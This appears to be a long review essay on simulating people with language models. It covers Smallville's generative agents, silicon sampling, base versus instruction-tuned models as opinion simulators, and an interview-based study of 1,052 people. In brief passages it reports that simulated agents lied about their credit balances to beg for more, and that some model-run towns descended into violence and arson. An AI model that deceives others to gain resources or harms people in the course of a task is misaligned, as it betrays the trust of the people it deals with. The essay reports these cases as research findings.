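It is less clear how much a simulated person should forget. Forgetting is a fault in an assistant, but a simulated neighbour who remembered every empty desk she had passed would not be very lifelike. *What to Keep, What to Forget* describes MemoryBank, a system in which memories fade along a curve taken from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured his own forgetting. Park and colleagues cite no data on human forgetting for their decay factor of 0.995, so there is little reason to expect a Smallville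 resident to forget what a person would.

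## What the Smallville experiments found and what later tests added

Park and colleagues ran all 25 residents together for two simulated days and counted what happened. They then interviewed residents and had people judge the answers to measure how much memory, reflection and planning add to the residents' believability.

### Interviewing the residents

The team wrote 25 questions, five for each of five abilities: describing oneself, remembering, planning, reacting and reflecting. The questions included who was running for mayor and what the resident would do if breakfast was burning. The full system answered as each resident, as did three versions that could not use some or all of the memory stream. Crowdworkers supplied a fifth set of answers. Each watched a replay of one resident's two days, read that resident's memories and answered in the resident's voice.

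A hundred judges each watched a replay of one resident and ranked the answers to five of the questions, from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rank online players.

| Who or what answered | Rating (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance that the full system ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
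| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

On the raw rankings, every difference between two rows was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory.

Some of the agents' answers show what memory and reflection contributed. Abigail Chen, an animator, had met Rajiv Patel but denied knowing him when she had no access to her memory. With access, she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Maria knew Wolfgang well, but without reflection she couldn't think of a birthday present for him because she didn't know what he liked. With reflection, she suggested books on music composition because he was interested in mathematical music.

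The system's win over the crowdworkers is less impressive than it sounds. Park and colleagues used the crowdworkers as a baseline for basic competence, not for the best a human could do, and had to replace four of the 25 for incoherent or out-of-character answers. A good novelist might well have beaten the system. The questions also favored the full system, because the team wrote them to require memories, plans and reflections, then removed those from the reduced versions. But the reduced versions answered from a history that the full system had built up. They would probably have done worse if they had simulated the two days themselves.

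### Why "eight standard deviations" is misleading

Park and colleagues report that the full system beat the version with no memory by an effect size of 8.16, "or eight standard deviations". An effect size is ordinarily the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On that scale 0.8 usually counts as large, so 8 would be extraordinary.

The σ in TrueSkill measures something else, namely how unsure the system still is about a rating. It shrinks as rankings come in. Four times as many judges would have roughly halved σ and doubled the reported effect, even if the answers had been exactly the same. (The usual formula doesn't give 8.16 here anyway. It gives 8.68 / 0.71, or about 12.)

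TrueSkill has a separate number, β, for how much a player's performance varies from one game to the next, and its usual value is 25/6, or about 4.2. The chance that A ranks above B is then:

P(A above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The last column of the table uses this formula and assumes that Park and colleagues kept the usual β. If they did, the full system's lead over the version with no memory is about two standard deviations of ordinary variation, which is still very large. The gain from reflection is smaller, since a judge would prefer the version without it about three times in ten.

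### The Valentine's Day party

At the start of the two days, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 residents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. Park and colleagues found the conversation behind each answer in the resident's memory stream, which showed that none of the residents had guessed.

They also asked each resident about all the others, and counted two residents as acquainted if each knew of the other. The density of the resulting network is the share of possible pairs who are acquainted:

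density = 2E / (V × (V − 1))

Here E is the number of acquainted pairs and V the number of residents. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from 50 pairs to 222 in a town of 25. The average resident gained almost 14 acquaintances in two days. That seems high for people with jobs, but Park and colleagues give no figures from a real town for comparison.

Isabella's invitation reached 12 residents, and five came. When the team interviewed the other seven, three mentioned other commitments. One of them, a painter named Rajiv, said he was too busy with his upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had never planned to go. Rajiv's excuse is itself generated text and may be unrelated to why the software kept him at home. The four who made no plan are more informative, since they show that an invitation can reach a resident's memory without changing what the resident does.

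All these numbers come from one run. If each of the 12 invited agents had an independent five-in-twelve chance of coming, most repeat runs would draw between two and eight guests.

### What "emergent" means when the party was planned

Park and colleagues call these behaviours emergent, meaning that nobody programmed the steps. In the abstract, they trace the party to a single suggestion, that Isabella wanted to hold one, but they also gave her the place, date and hours, and wrote into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus. The model and the software around it produced the invitations, the decorating, Maria's request that Klaus come with her, and the arrivals at five o'clock.

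Researchers who build agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals interact, usually mean more than this by emergence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the journal version of their review, give the example of starlings, which form a single moving cloud although each bird only responds to its neighbours and none is trying to make a cloud. The party differs because Isabella was trying to hold one, and people came because she or her friends had asked them to. The news about Sam is closer to the starling example, because residents passed it on when he wasn't there. John, for instance, had heard it from someone else by the time he and Tom discussed Sam's chances.

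Larooij and Törnberg also point out that a language model is trained on a great deal of social science, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may be one the model learned from published studies. The same doubt applies to Smallville's party, because parties are so common in human writing. A more convincing test would be to give one resident an intention that stories rarely contain and see whether the other residents could still organise themselves around it.

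### Forgetting, inventing and agreeing

The residents made some mistakes in interviews. When an interviewer asked Tom about the party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. The software had retrieved his memory of their plan to talk but not his memory of the invitation. Rajiv said he hadn't followed the election closely, even though he had heard that Sam was running.

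Residents seldom made up whole events, but they did add details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for office and then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. The model had drawn on its general knowledge of the economist, which Yuriko had no reason to apply to her neighbour.

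Residents also misread places. Some walked into an occupied one-person bathroom in the dormitory, presumably because most dormitory bathrooms hold several people, and some entered shops that had closed at five. Park and colleagues thought that better descriptions would fix this, such as calling the room a "one-person bathroom". Residents also chose less suitable places for some activities as they learned about more of the town. Many had lunch at the café at first, but some began going to the bar for lunch once they knew it existed.

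The residents were also too polite and agreeable. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended by saying it was good talking to him as always. Other residents suggested that Isabella include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event in her party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no. Over time her interests changed to match these suggestions, and when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The architecture probably contributed to this change by rebuilding her description from memories of those conversations.

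Park and colleagues reasonably suspected that instruction tuning made the residents so polite, but they couldn't test this because they ran the town on only one model. Residents who stop to chat and welcome every suggestion will spread news and make friends quickly, so the two-day totals of 13 informed residents and 172 new acquaintances may partly reflect this politeness. Attendance is harder to explain by politeness, because residents who liked the idea of the party still had to add it to their plans.

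### More residents and longer runs

Other groups soon built bigger towns. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (Xiao, Yin and Shan, 2023) describes a simulated island township of more than a hundred agents, where lead contaminates the desalination plant. To make the population more varied, the team tried to undo some of the model's harmlessness training. They also repeated a run from the same starting conditions, which the Smallville team had not done. The residents' movements in different runs had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is reassuring, but most people's movements follow from where they live and work, and a rumour could spread differently each time even if everybody went to the usual places.

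Tang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GenSim*, describe a platform for 100,000 agents. One round of a simulated job market with that many agents took about 4.3 hours on a server with eight graphics processors. To justify the scale, they had a model predict people's film ratings ten times at each of several sample sizes, from 3,200 ratings to 3.2 million. The results varied much less with the larger samples. However, a large sample doesn't correct a bias that all the agents share, such as being too polite.

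Tang and colleagues warn that errors can build up from round to round in long simulations, and they retrain the model during a simulation on corrected examples. This raised their scores, but the scores were another language model's ratings of how reasonable the behaviour was. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) compares several existing methods with a new one that links each agent's state to the trend in the whole group. All the existing methods got worse when they ran beyond their default length. The best of them scored 1.25 and the new method 0.31 on a measure of how far the simulated distribution was from the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

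In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days each. The agents could vote on laws, steal and commit arson, and they died if they ran out of energy. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions and differed only in their language model.

| Model | Alive at the end | Violence | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | Strong |
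| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all within four days | Extreme | Low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Low | None |
| All four mixed | 3 of 10 | Medium | Fragile |

These were their makers' cheaper models, not their best. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and say that repeat runs produced different numbers but kept the same general character. They built the platform to test AI agents and don't present the towns as models of human ones. Still, the table shows a problem for anyone who wants to learn about people this way. A researcher asking what ten townspeople would do under these rules could have concluded that they would govern themselves peacefully or that they would all be dead within a week, depending on which company's model the researcher used.

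### Do simulated people grow alike?

Isabella's new love of literature suggests that residents who keep agreeing with one another will end up the same. *Emergence World* contains something similar. In the Claude town, residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and 98% were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. They also used only five of the 20 available labels for their relationships. (All this harmony did not make them honest. In 18 confirmed cases, a resident begged for credits, claiming to have none, while the town's ledger showed a positive balance.)

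Larooij and Törnberg describe a study that compared agents with people more directly. Yang and colleagues simulated the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later votes, and found that the effect was stronger among the agents than among humans.

Some of the sameness among agents is present before they interact. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) gave GPT-4 Smallville-style biographies of 310 characters and had each character rate itself on 1,710 adjectives, repeating a 2004 study of 310 people. The characters' answers formed groups of related traits that only partly matched the human ones, and the adjectives within each group correlated more strongly than they do for people. All 310 characters gave the same rating on seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "illiterate" and "flammable".

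But agents don't always converge. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and finds that an agent's posts were as likely to move away from the community's average as towards it. The agents that posted the most changed the least. Many different users set up Moltbook's agents for their own purposes, whereas one model generated the behavior of every agent in Smallville. This difference may affect convergence more than the length of a simulation does. There is better evidence that errors accumulate in long runs than that personalities blend.

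*AIvilization v0* (2026) may eventually help answer the question, since it reports on a public society of agents that has been running since late August 2025. But human users create the agents, talk to them and give them instructions, so a user could have caused any change in a character.

### Believability as a form of evidence

Larooij and Törnberg argue that most of this research has not shown that its simulations are good enough for their purpose. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, and most drew their conclusions from a single run. Smallville's evidence was the judges' rankings and a general resemblance to how news and friendships spread. Another group later built a cheaper version of Smallville's agents, printed some of their interview answers, and concluded without any quantitative comparison that the answers were not obviously less believable.

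People have traditionally trusted a simulation either because it matches real data closely or because it is so simple that anyone can see why it behaves as it does. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is the simple kind. Its residents follow one rule about their neighbours, and a reader can trace how the town becomes divided even if nobody is very intolerant. Smallville does not match any actual town, and nobody can trace through the language model's billions of parameters why Rajiv stayed at home. Larooij and Törnberg worry that such simulations meet neither standard and contribute no theory or findings.

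Running a simulation many times with small changes would at least show which results are stable. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, did this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The persona always described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff, but the team wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the format alone moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but by one point with another model, so a researcher can't tell in advance whether the layout of a persona will matter.

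Such checks used to be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg give an example with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. They give the second figure as half a million, which looks like an error. At the lower price, cost does little to justify relying on one run.

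### The case for a prototype

Defenders of these simulations usually argue, as Park and colleagues did for SimReddit, that a prototype does not have to predict anything. Park and colleagues proposed Smallville for creating game characters, rehearsing conversations and trying out designs, and they wanted it to complement, not replace, the people a design affects. Believability is the goal in a game, so asking people to rank characters is the right test. Even Larooij and Törnberg accept that these simulations may be most useful for prototyping ideas and early theory development.

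Ye and colleagues make the standard of evidence depend on the claim. Using a simulation to suggest possibilities takes only modest evidence, explaining why something happens takes more, and recommending a policy takes the most. But they would still want an exploratory result to hold when the prompt, random seed or model changes. One run is enough to show that simulated residents can organise a party, but not that news of a party typically reaches half the town.

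The defence also doesn't cover everything Park and colleagues proposed. They mention testing social science theories, which requires a simulated town to behave like a real one. The residents' politeness is a problem even for uses that don't involve prediction. One suggested use is practising difficult conversations safely, but a partner who rarely says no, like Isabella, gives little practice for an argument.

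## Base and instruction-tuned models compared as simulators of opinion

Park and colleagues ran SimReddit, their simulated forum of 2022, on davinci, the base version of GPT-3. For Smallville, their simulated town of 2023, they switched to the instruction-tuned model behind ChatGPT. Its ability to follow instructions was very useful because Smallville's software sends it separate prompts for planning, rating and reflecting. But its developers had trained it to be one helpful assistant, and the Stanford team used it to play 25 different people.

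Some sameness among agents is acceptable in a simulated small town but not in a simulated opinion poll, which is meant to measure how people differ. Political scientists were already trying to simulate polls in 2022, and they began with the same base model as SimReddit.

### Silicon samples

A few weeks after the SimReddit paper appeared, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, used davinci to answer surveys about American politics. People who write on the internet aren't a representative sample of voters, so davinci's unprompted answers wouldn't be either. To correct this, the team took the respondents of a real national survey, turned each one's details into a short first-person description, and had the model complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the result a silicon sample. The calculation behind it is:

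share voting Republican = sum over all descriptions of p(Republican, given the description) × share of voters who fit the description

The model supplies only the first factor, and the real survey supplies the second.

The method works only if the model has what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in its output mirror, to a sufficient degree, those in real groups. They set four tests for it: readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones, readers can infer the respondent's background from the answers, the answers follow naturally from the description given to the model, and the answers relate to one another as real people's do.

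In one study, davinci listed four words to describe each party, as real partisans had done. Judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of davinci's came from people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of davinci's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The vote shares in the silicon samples were also close to those in the survey. Mitt Romney's simulated share in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% in the survey, and Donald Trump's in 2016 was 43.2%, against 47.7%. For 2020, after the model's training data ended, Trump's simulated share was 47.2%, against 41.2%. The simulated vote matched the real person's 85–89% of the time. However, the descriptions included the person's party and ideology, and assuming that everyone votes for their own party would predict most of the votes correctly. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and only 53–62%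 for pure independents.

The last study is better evidence. Argyle and colleagues gave davinci eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict the twelfth, then measured how strongly each pair of answers was related. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strengths differed from the real ones by only 0.026 on average. They did not expect individual answers to match. Generating the word lists had cost them $29, and they recommended silicon samples for trying out ideas before paying for a real survey.

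### How to measure a match of opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared base and tuned models directly. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took the model's next-token probabilities for the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) and rescaled them to sum to 1.

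They compared the result with the human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. With N options, the match is:

match = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Take an invented question with three ordered options that people answer 50%, 30% and 20%, and a tuned model that puts 95% on the first option, 3% on the second and 2% on the third. Turning the human answers into the model's means moving 27% of them by one step and 18% by two:

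distance = 0.27 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 = 0.63

match = 1 − 0.63/2 = 0.685

If the options are scored 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 0.61 for the human answers and 0.105 for the model's. The model has picked the most popular answer, but its answers have 83% less variance than the human ones.

| | Perfect copy of the poll | Tuned model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50/30/20 | 95/3/2 | 33/33/33 |
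| Match | 1 | 0.685 | 0.85 |
| Variance | 0.61 | 0.105 | 0.67 |
| Individuals matched, out of 100 | 38 | 49 | 33 |

As in the town divided over a new road, the one-sided simulation beats a perfect copy of the poll on individual accuracy.

### What human feedback did to the opinions

The match scores for two of OpenAI's models show two separate effects of tuning:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
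|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Of the groups compared, moderates and people on low incomes had opinions closest to the base model's answers, while liberals and people on high incomes had opinions closest to the tuned model's. Santurkar and colleagues note that the tuned model's result fits the published description of the people OpenAI had paid to rate answers, who were mostly young and educated.

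But the tuned model matched every group in the table worse than the base model did, including liberals. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, which exaggerates Democrats' support for him. When the researchers shifted each group's real answers towards the most popular one, text-davinci-003 resembled the exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates.

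Describing a group in the prompt helped most models match its opinions a little better. The team tried three ways of doing this for 22 groups and kept the best result for each question, but the groups that a model had matched badly before still lagged behind the others.

Tuning doesn't always lower scores this much. AI21's tuned model scored 0.804 for moderates and its untuned counterpart scored 0.810, although the company's descriptions left some doubt about whether the counterpart was untuned.

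The base models' scores also deserve some suspicion. OpenAI's ada, a much smaller base model, beat davinci for every group in the table. A base model can look representative just by spreading its answers almost evenly across the options. In the invented example, an even spread scores 0.85 without any knowledge of public opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger base models often answer almost evenly, whatever the question and however Americans had answered it.

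### Why tuning narrows the answers

In base training, the penalty for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If people's answers split 50/30/20, the average penalty is 1.03 for a model that predicts 50/30/20 and 1.86 for one that predicts 95/3/2. The penalty is high when a model treats a common answer as rare, so this training favours models that reproduce the full range of what people write.

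Reinforcement learning scores only the replies a model gives, so it does not penalize the model for answers it never gives. If raters slightly prefer one answer, the model gets the highest average score by giving that answer every time. The formula that janus discussed multiplies each reply's probability by exp(score/β). Under this formula, shifting three answers from 50%, 30% and 20% to 95%, 3% and 2% requires the first to have an advantage of ln 19, or 2.94, in score/β over the others. With β at 0.001, that is a difference of only 0.003 in the raters' score, though real training stops short of the formula's result.

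For an assistant, narrowing is mostly a good thing. Two people who ask the same question about a medicine should get the same answer.

Raising the temperature can reliably match the tuned model's answers to public opinion only if the researcher already knows the poll result. At a temperature of about 5.3, the model's 95/3/2 would become 50/26/24, which is quite close to the real split, but a question on which 95% of people really do agree needs a temperature of 1. Free text written at 5.3 would also be gibberish.

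The problem persists in newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on a large collection of human behaviour and found that tuning made the models less human-like in every family tested. Base models improved from one generation to the next, but the gap between them and their tuned versions widened. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that general tuning removed half the spread of survey answers and hardly improved accuracy. The reported losses, which include the effects of further training on survey data, varied widely between populations. Western, rich and democratic populations kept 70–87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%.

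### One answer, many answers or a stated distribution

A researcher can ask a model for one answer, sample many answers, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. On the invented question, a single answer would almost certainly be the first option, and the researcher would learn nothing about the other half of the population. A thousand samples would give about 950, 30 and 20 answers for the three options. Reading the token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues did, gives the same information without sampling.

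Asking for percentages avoids much of the problem. Even a model that always gives its single most likely reply can reply "50%, 30%, 20%".

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested language models with a biased coin. Their token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the coin's true odds, but they did much better when they stated the odds or wrote out 30 flips in one reply. The paper calls this difference a "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

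In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same gap in opinion surveys. On more than half the questions, a tuned model playing the same persona gave the same answer every time. Tuned models did worse than their base models in every family they could compare, and each further stage of tuning widened the difference. Asking once for the whole distribution produced less than half the error of adding up the answers of many personas.

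A stated distribution, though, forecasts a group's opinions without simulating its individual members, so it can't provide agents that reply to posts or attend parties. It also doesn't show whether the people who oppose a new road are the same ones who oppose a new tax. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes emulation, in which the model answers as a person would, from estimation, in which it describes how people answer. A pollster who wants one percentage needs only estimation, but SimReddit and Smallville depend on emulation.

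Some methods fall between the two. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and software compares the embedding of that text with those of reference statements for each point on a rating scale. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked people's interest in buying the products about 90% as reliably as repeating the survey would, and the ratings had a realistic spread. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from requiring the model to answer with a single letter.

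### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

The largest comparison so far is by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, and had 45 models predict how a described group had answered. Their score uses the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to agree:

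score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even guess's distance from people)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. (The 95/3/2 model above would score −170 on its one question. In practice, Hu and colleagues average the bottom of the fraction over a whole dataset, so that near-even questions don't produce absurd scores.)

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Instruction tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, from 13.3 to 27.6, but it often lowered the scores of small models. One tuned model with 7 billion parameters scored −21.4.

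The effect of tuning depended strongly on how much people disagreed, which the average does not show. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement on each question using normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers split evenly. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning added up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942), reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, then became a loss. With three options, a 65/20/15 split has an entropy of about 0.8. The 50/30/20 question has an entropy of 0.94, well inside the range where tuning hurts.

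They also split the overall effect of tuning into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from better instruction following, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied answers.

These results are weaker evidence that tuned models can simulate people than they appear to be. Hu and colleagues used the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because each kind of model does best with that method. This means the base models were emulating respondents, while the tuned models were estimating how respondents would answer. A high score shows that a tuned model can forecast a poll, but is little evidence that it could play a thousand different respondents. The tuned models also did worse on divisive questions, even though they were using the method that suits them.

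The newest models in SimBench date from early 2025, and later ones may well score higher. More reasoning may not help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, at 39.5, when allowed to reason before answering. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess across the answer options on tests of manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, traits that assistant training discourages. A designer simulating a forum to find potential problems would want to include people with these traits.

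### Base models with a life story

If a base model continues a text as its likely author would, a longer text by one person should identify that author more precisely than a list of traits. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) built a method called Anthology on this idea in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 invented life stories. One narrator, in their sixties, recalls breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk and a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses at 29 cents a stem.

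The stories seldom mention all the demographic details a pollster wants, so the team asked each narrator about age, income and so on several times and recorded how often each answer came up. They then paired every real respondent with the narrator most likely to share that person's traits, placed that narrator's story in the prompt, and asked questions from three Pew surveys.

The paper reports improvements of up to 18% in matching people's answers and 27% in matching the correlations between them. These figures measure the benefit of choosing the right story over a random one. The gain over a plain description of the person is smaller. With Llama 3 70B, the Wasserstein distance was 3% to 10% lower than with the better of two such descriptions, but was still more than three times the distance between two random halves of the real sample. With the other model, Mixtral, freely written life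 stories did worse than a short biography on two of the three surveys.

Longer stories worked better. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, replaced the single question with a simulated interview, which produced life stories averaging 2,500 tokens. They used them to study how Democrats and Republicans see each other, and compared the results with a GPT-4o version of Park and colleagues' later agents, in which simulated experts first wrote notes about each person. The measure they used, Cohen's d, is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the spread of individual ratings, so dividing the gap by d gives the spread. On the Democratic half of one survey:

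| | Gap | Cohen's d | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o agents | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small (base) with interviews | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The tuned model came closer to the size of the gap, but its simulated partisans varied less than half as much as real ones. The base model erred in the opposite direction, with too small a gap and too much variety. Overall, its answers were still closer to people's, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.080 against 0.155 for the tuned model. The two systems differ in more than their tuning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) has since used the same kind of interview to create groups of simulated people.

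### The case against base models

Base models easily contradict themselves or go off topic. In the simulated interviews, a narrator born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state. The model also produced web-page code and, once, a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. Kang and colleagues had a tuned model check every answer and reject those with contradictions or stray text. This check cut the distance between simulated and real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

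Base models can be even worse without long stories. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and models the same survey experiments, which used short descriptions with different combinations of details. The base models gave many more invalid answers than the tuned ones, and their valid answers were so unstable that the study warns against reading much into them. The tuned models were steadier but varied less than people did. A researcher who needs answers to many questions in limited time might reasonably prefer a tuned model, even if its answers are a little too uniform.

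Narrow answers also have causes other than tuning. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with conventional statistical models trained to predict survey answers, and found too little variance in both. Predictions of a person's answer from a few facts tend towards the average, because the facts leave so much out. The language models produced more realistic variety than the conventional ones. Removing only the safety training from a tuned model evidently doesn't restore the base model. In the study's test of two tuned models, this raised the variance of one from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human level but lowered that of the other from 0.67 to 0.45.

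This objection is a good reason not to blame tuning for every narrow result, but it doesn't explain why tuned models do worse than their own base models when both receive the same facts.

### A base model to write and a tuned model to choose

The Berkeley group behind the simulated interviews has since tried to combine the two kinds of model. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers that narrows with each line of a conversation, much as Shanahan and colleagues described a mixture of characters. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning largely fixes the mixture on a single speaker, the assistant.

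Researchers tested seven pairs of base and tuned models on five collections of real conversations, removing a person's turn and having each model write eight replacements. On a score where 1 means two sets of text are indistinguishable, the base models got 0.95–0.97 for Reddit threads and for people's messages to chatbots. The tuned models scored well below that, and gave low probability to what people had actually written and high probability to their own output.

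In a travel-planning task, for example, the "user" has a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other party opens by asking how they are. The real person said they were all right and thanked them, and the base model's reply was similar. The tuned model's reply was that it was in town for the day, wanted recommendations, and would like COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models' messages contained three to seven times as many wishes as people's messages did. The tuned models used the description of a person as a list of points to get across, which may be how their better following of persona instructions shows up in conversation.

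The comparison put the tuned models at somewhat of a disadvantage because they received only a short instruction to continue as the user. A more careful prompt might have made their replies less eager. The tests also measured conversation, so the results apply more directly to SimReddit than to opinion polls.

In the group's tandem model, the base model generates several candidate replies and a tuned model selects one without changing it. The selected replies were almost as varied as the base model's own writing. In conversations about booking travel, the tandem model's order of requests and answers was also closer to the human order than any single model's, with a divergence of 0.280 over three turns, compared with 0.325–0.331 for base models and 0.321–0.389 for tuned ones. Choosing among replies doesn't solve every problem, because both kinds of model have far more knowledge than most people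 and neither is good at convincingly simulating ignorance.

The largest pair in these tests had 24 billion parameters, because such comparisons require a base model that outsiders can run. In 2022, Park and colleagues could pay to use the base version of OpenAI's leading model. Developers now seldom offer base versions of their strongest models. Moon and colleagues point out that every tuned model was once a base model, so a developer could provide access just by keeping the earlier copy. Until more developers do, researchers can't test whether the untuned version of a model they already use is the best simulator of public opinion.

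## Simulating 1,052 real people from interviews

Researchers can measure how accurately a model simulates an individual only if that person is real, unlike invented characters such as Isabella Rodriguez. A few months after the Smallville paper appeared, Park and colleagues began pilot interviews for a study of 1,052 American adults. The study gave the model far more information about each person than the few facts used in the silicon samples of 2022, and measured how often the model got that person's answers right.

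### Two hours with an AI interviewer

In the summer of 2024, the survey firm Bovitz recruited participants from an online panel that people join voluntarily, with quotas on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant began with an interview of about two hours.

The team wanted questions written by somebody else, so that they couldn't favour topics that would help predict the surveys. They shortened the script of the American Voices Project, which interviews a cross-section of Americans about their lives. The shortened script has 99 questions. It allows more than ten minutes for the participant's life story, then moves on to neighbourhood, work, politics, race, health, religion and money.

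Conducting more than 2,000 hours of interviews would have required a large staff, so Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer. They named it Isabella, like the café owner in Smallville, and based its design on Smallville's agents. One model reads the scripted questions aloud and another transcribes the replies. GPT-4o then either writes a follow-up question or moves on, within a time limit for each topic. GPT-4o's prompt contains the latest 5,000 characters of the conversation and short notes on the earlier parts, which are a simple version of Smallville's reflections. If a participant mentions enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the next question might be about trails they remember. Participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI. They spoke an average of 6,491 words and were asked an average of 82 follow-up questions.

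The AI conducted 25 of the 35 pilot interviews and people conducted the other ten. The two sets of transcripts were equally good for predicting survey answers, but ten human interviews are too few to rule out a modest advantage for human interviewers.

After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the core of the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances since 1972. They also played five economic games for real money, filled in a 44-item personality inventory and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

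By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round, and 1,052 of them finished the second. Park and colleagues also simulated 415 people who did not finish the second round. These simulations were about four points less accurate, though richer information improved them almost as much as it did for people who finished. The simulations were least accurate for people without a high school diploma, who made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%. Accuracy for Americans in general is therefore probably a little lower than the published figures.

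### From a transcript to an answer

The current simulations are much simpler than a Smallville resident, with no memory stream, retrieval or planning. The software gives Claude Opus 5.5 the whole interview transcript, up to four survey questions with their answer options, and an instruction to answer as the interviewee would.

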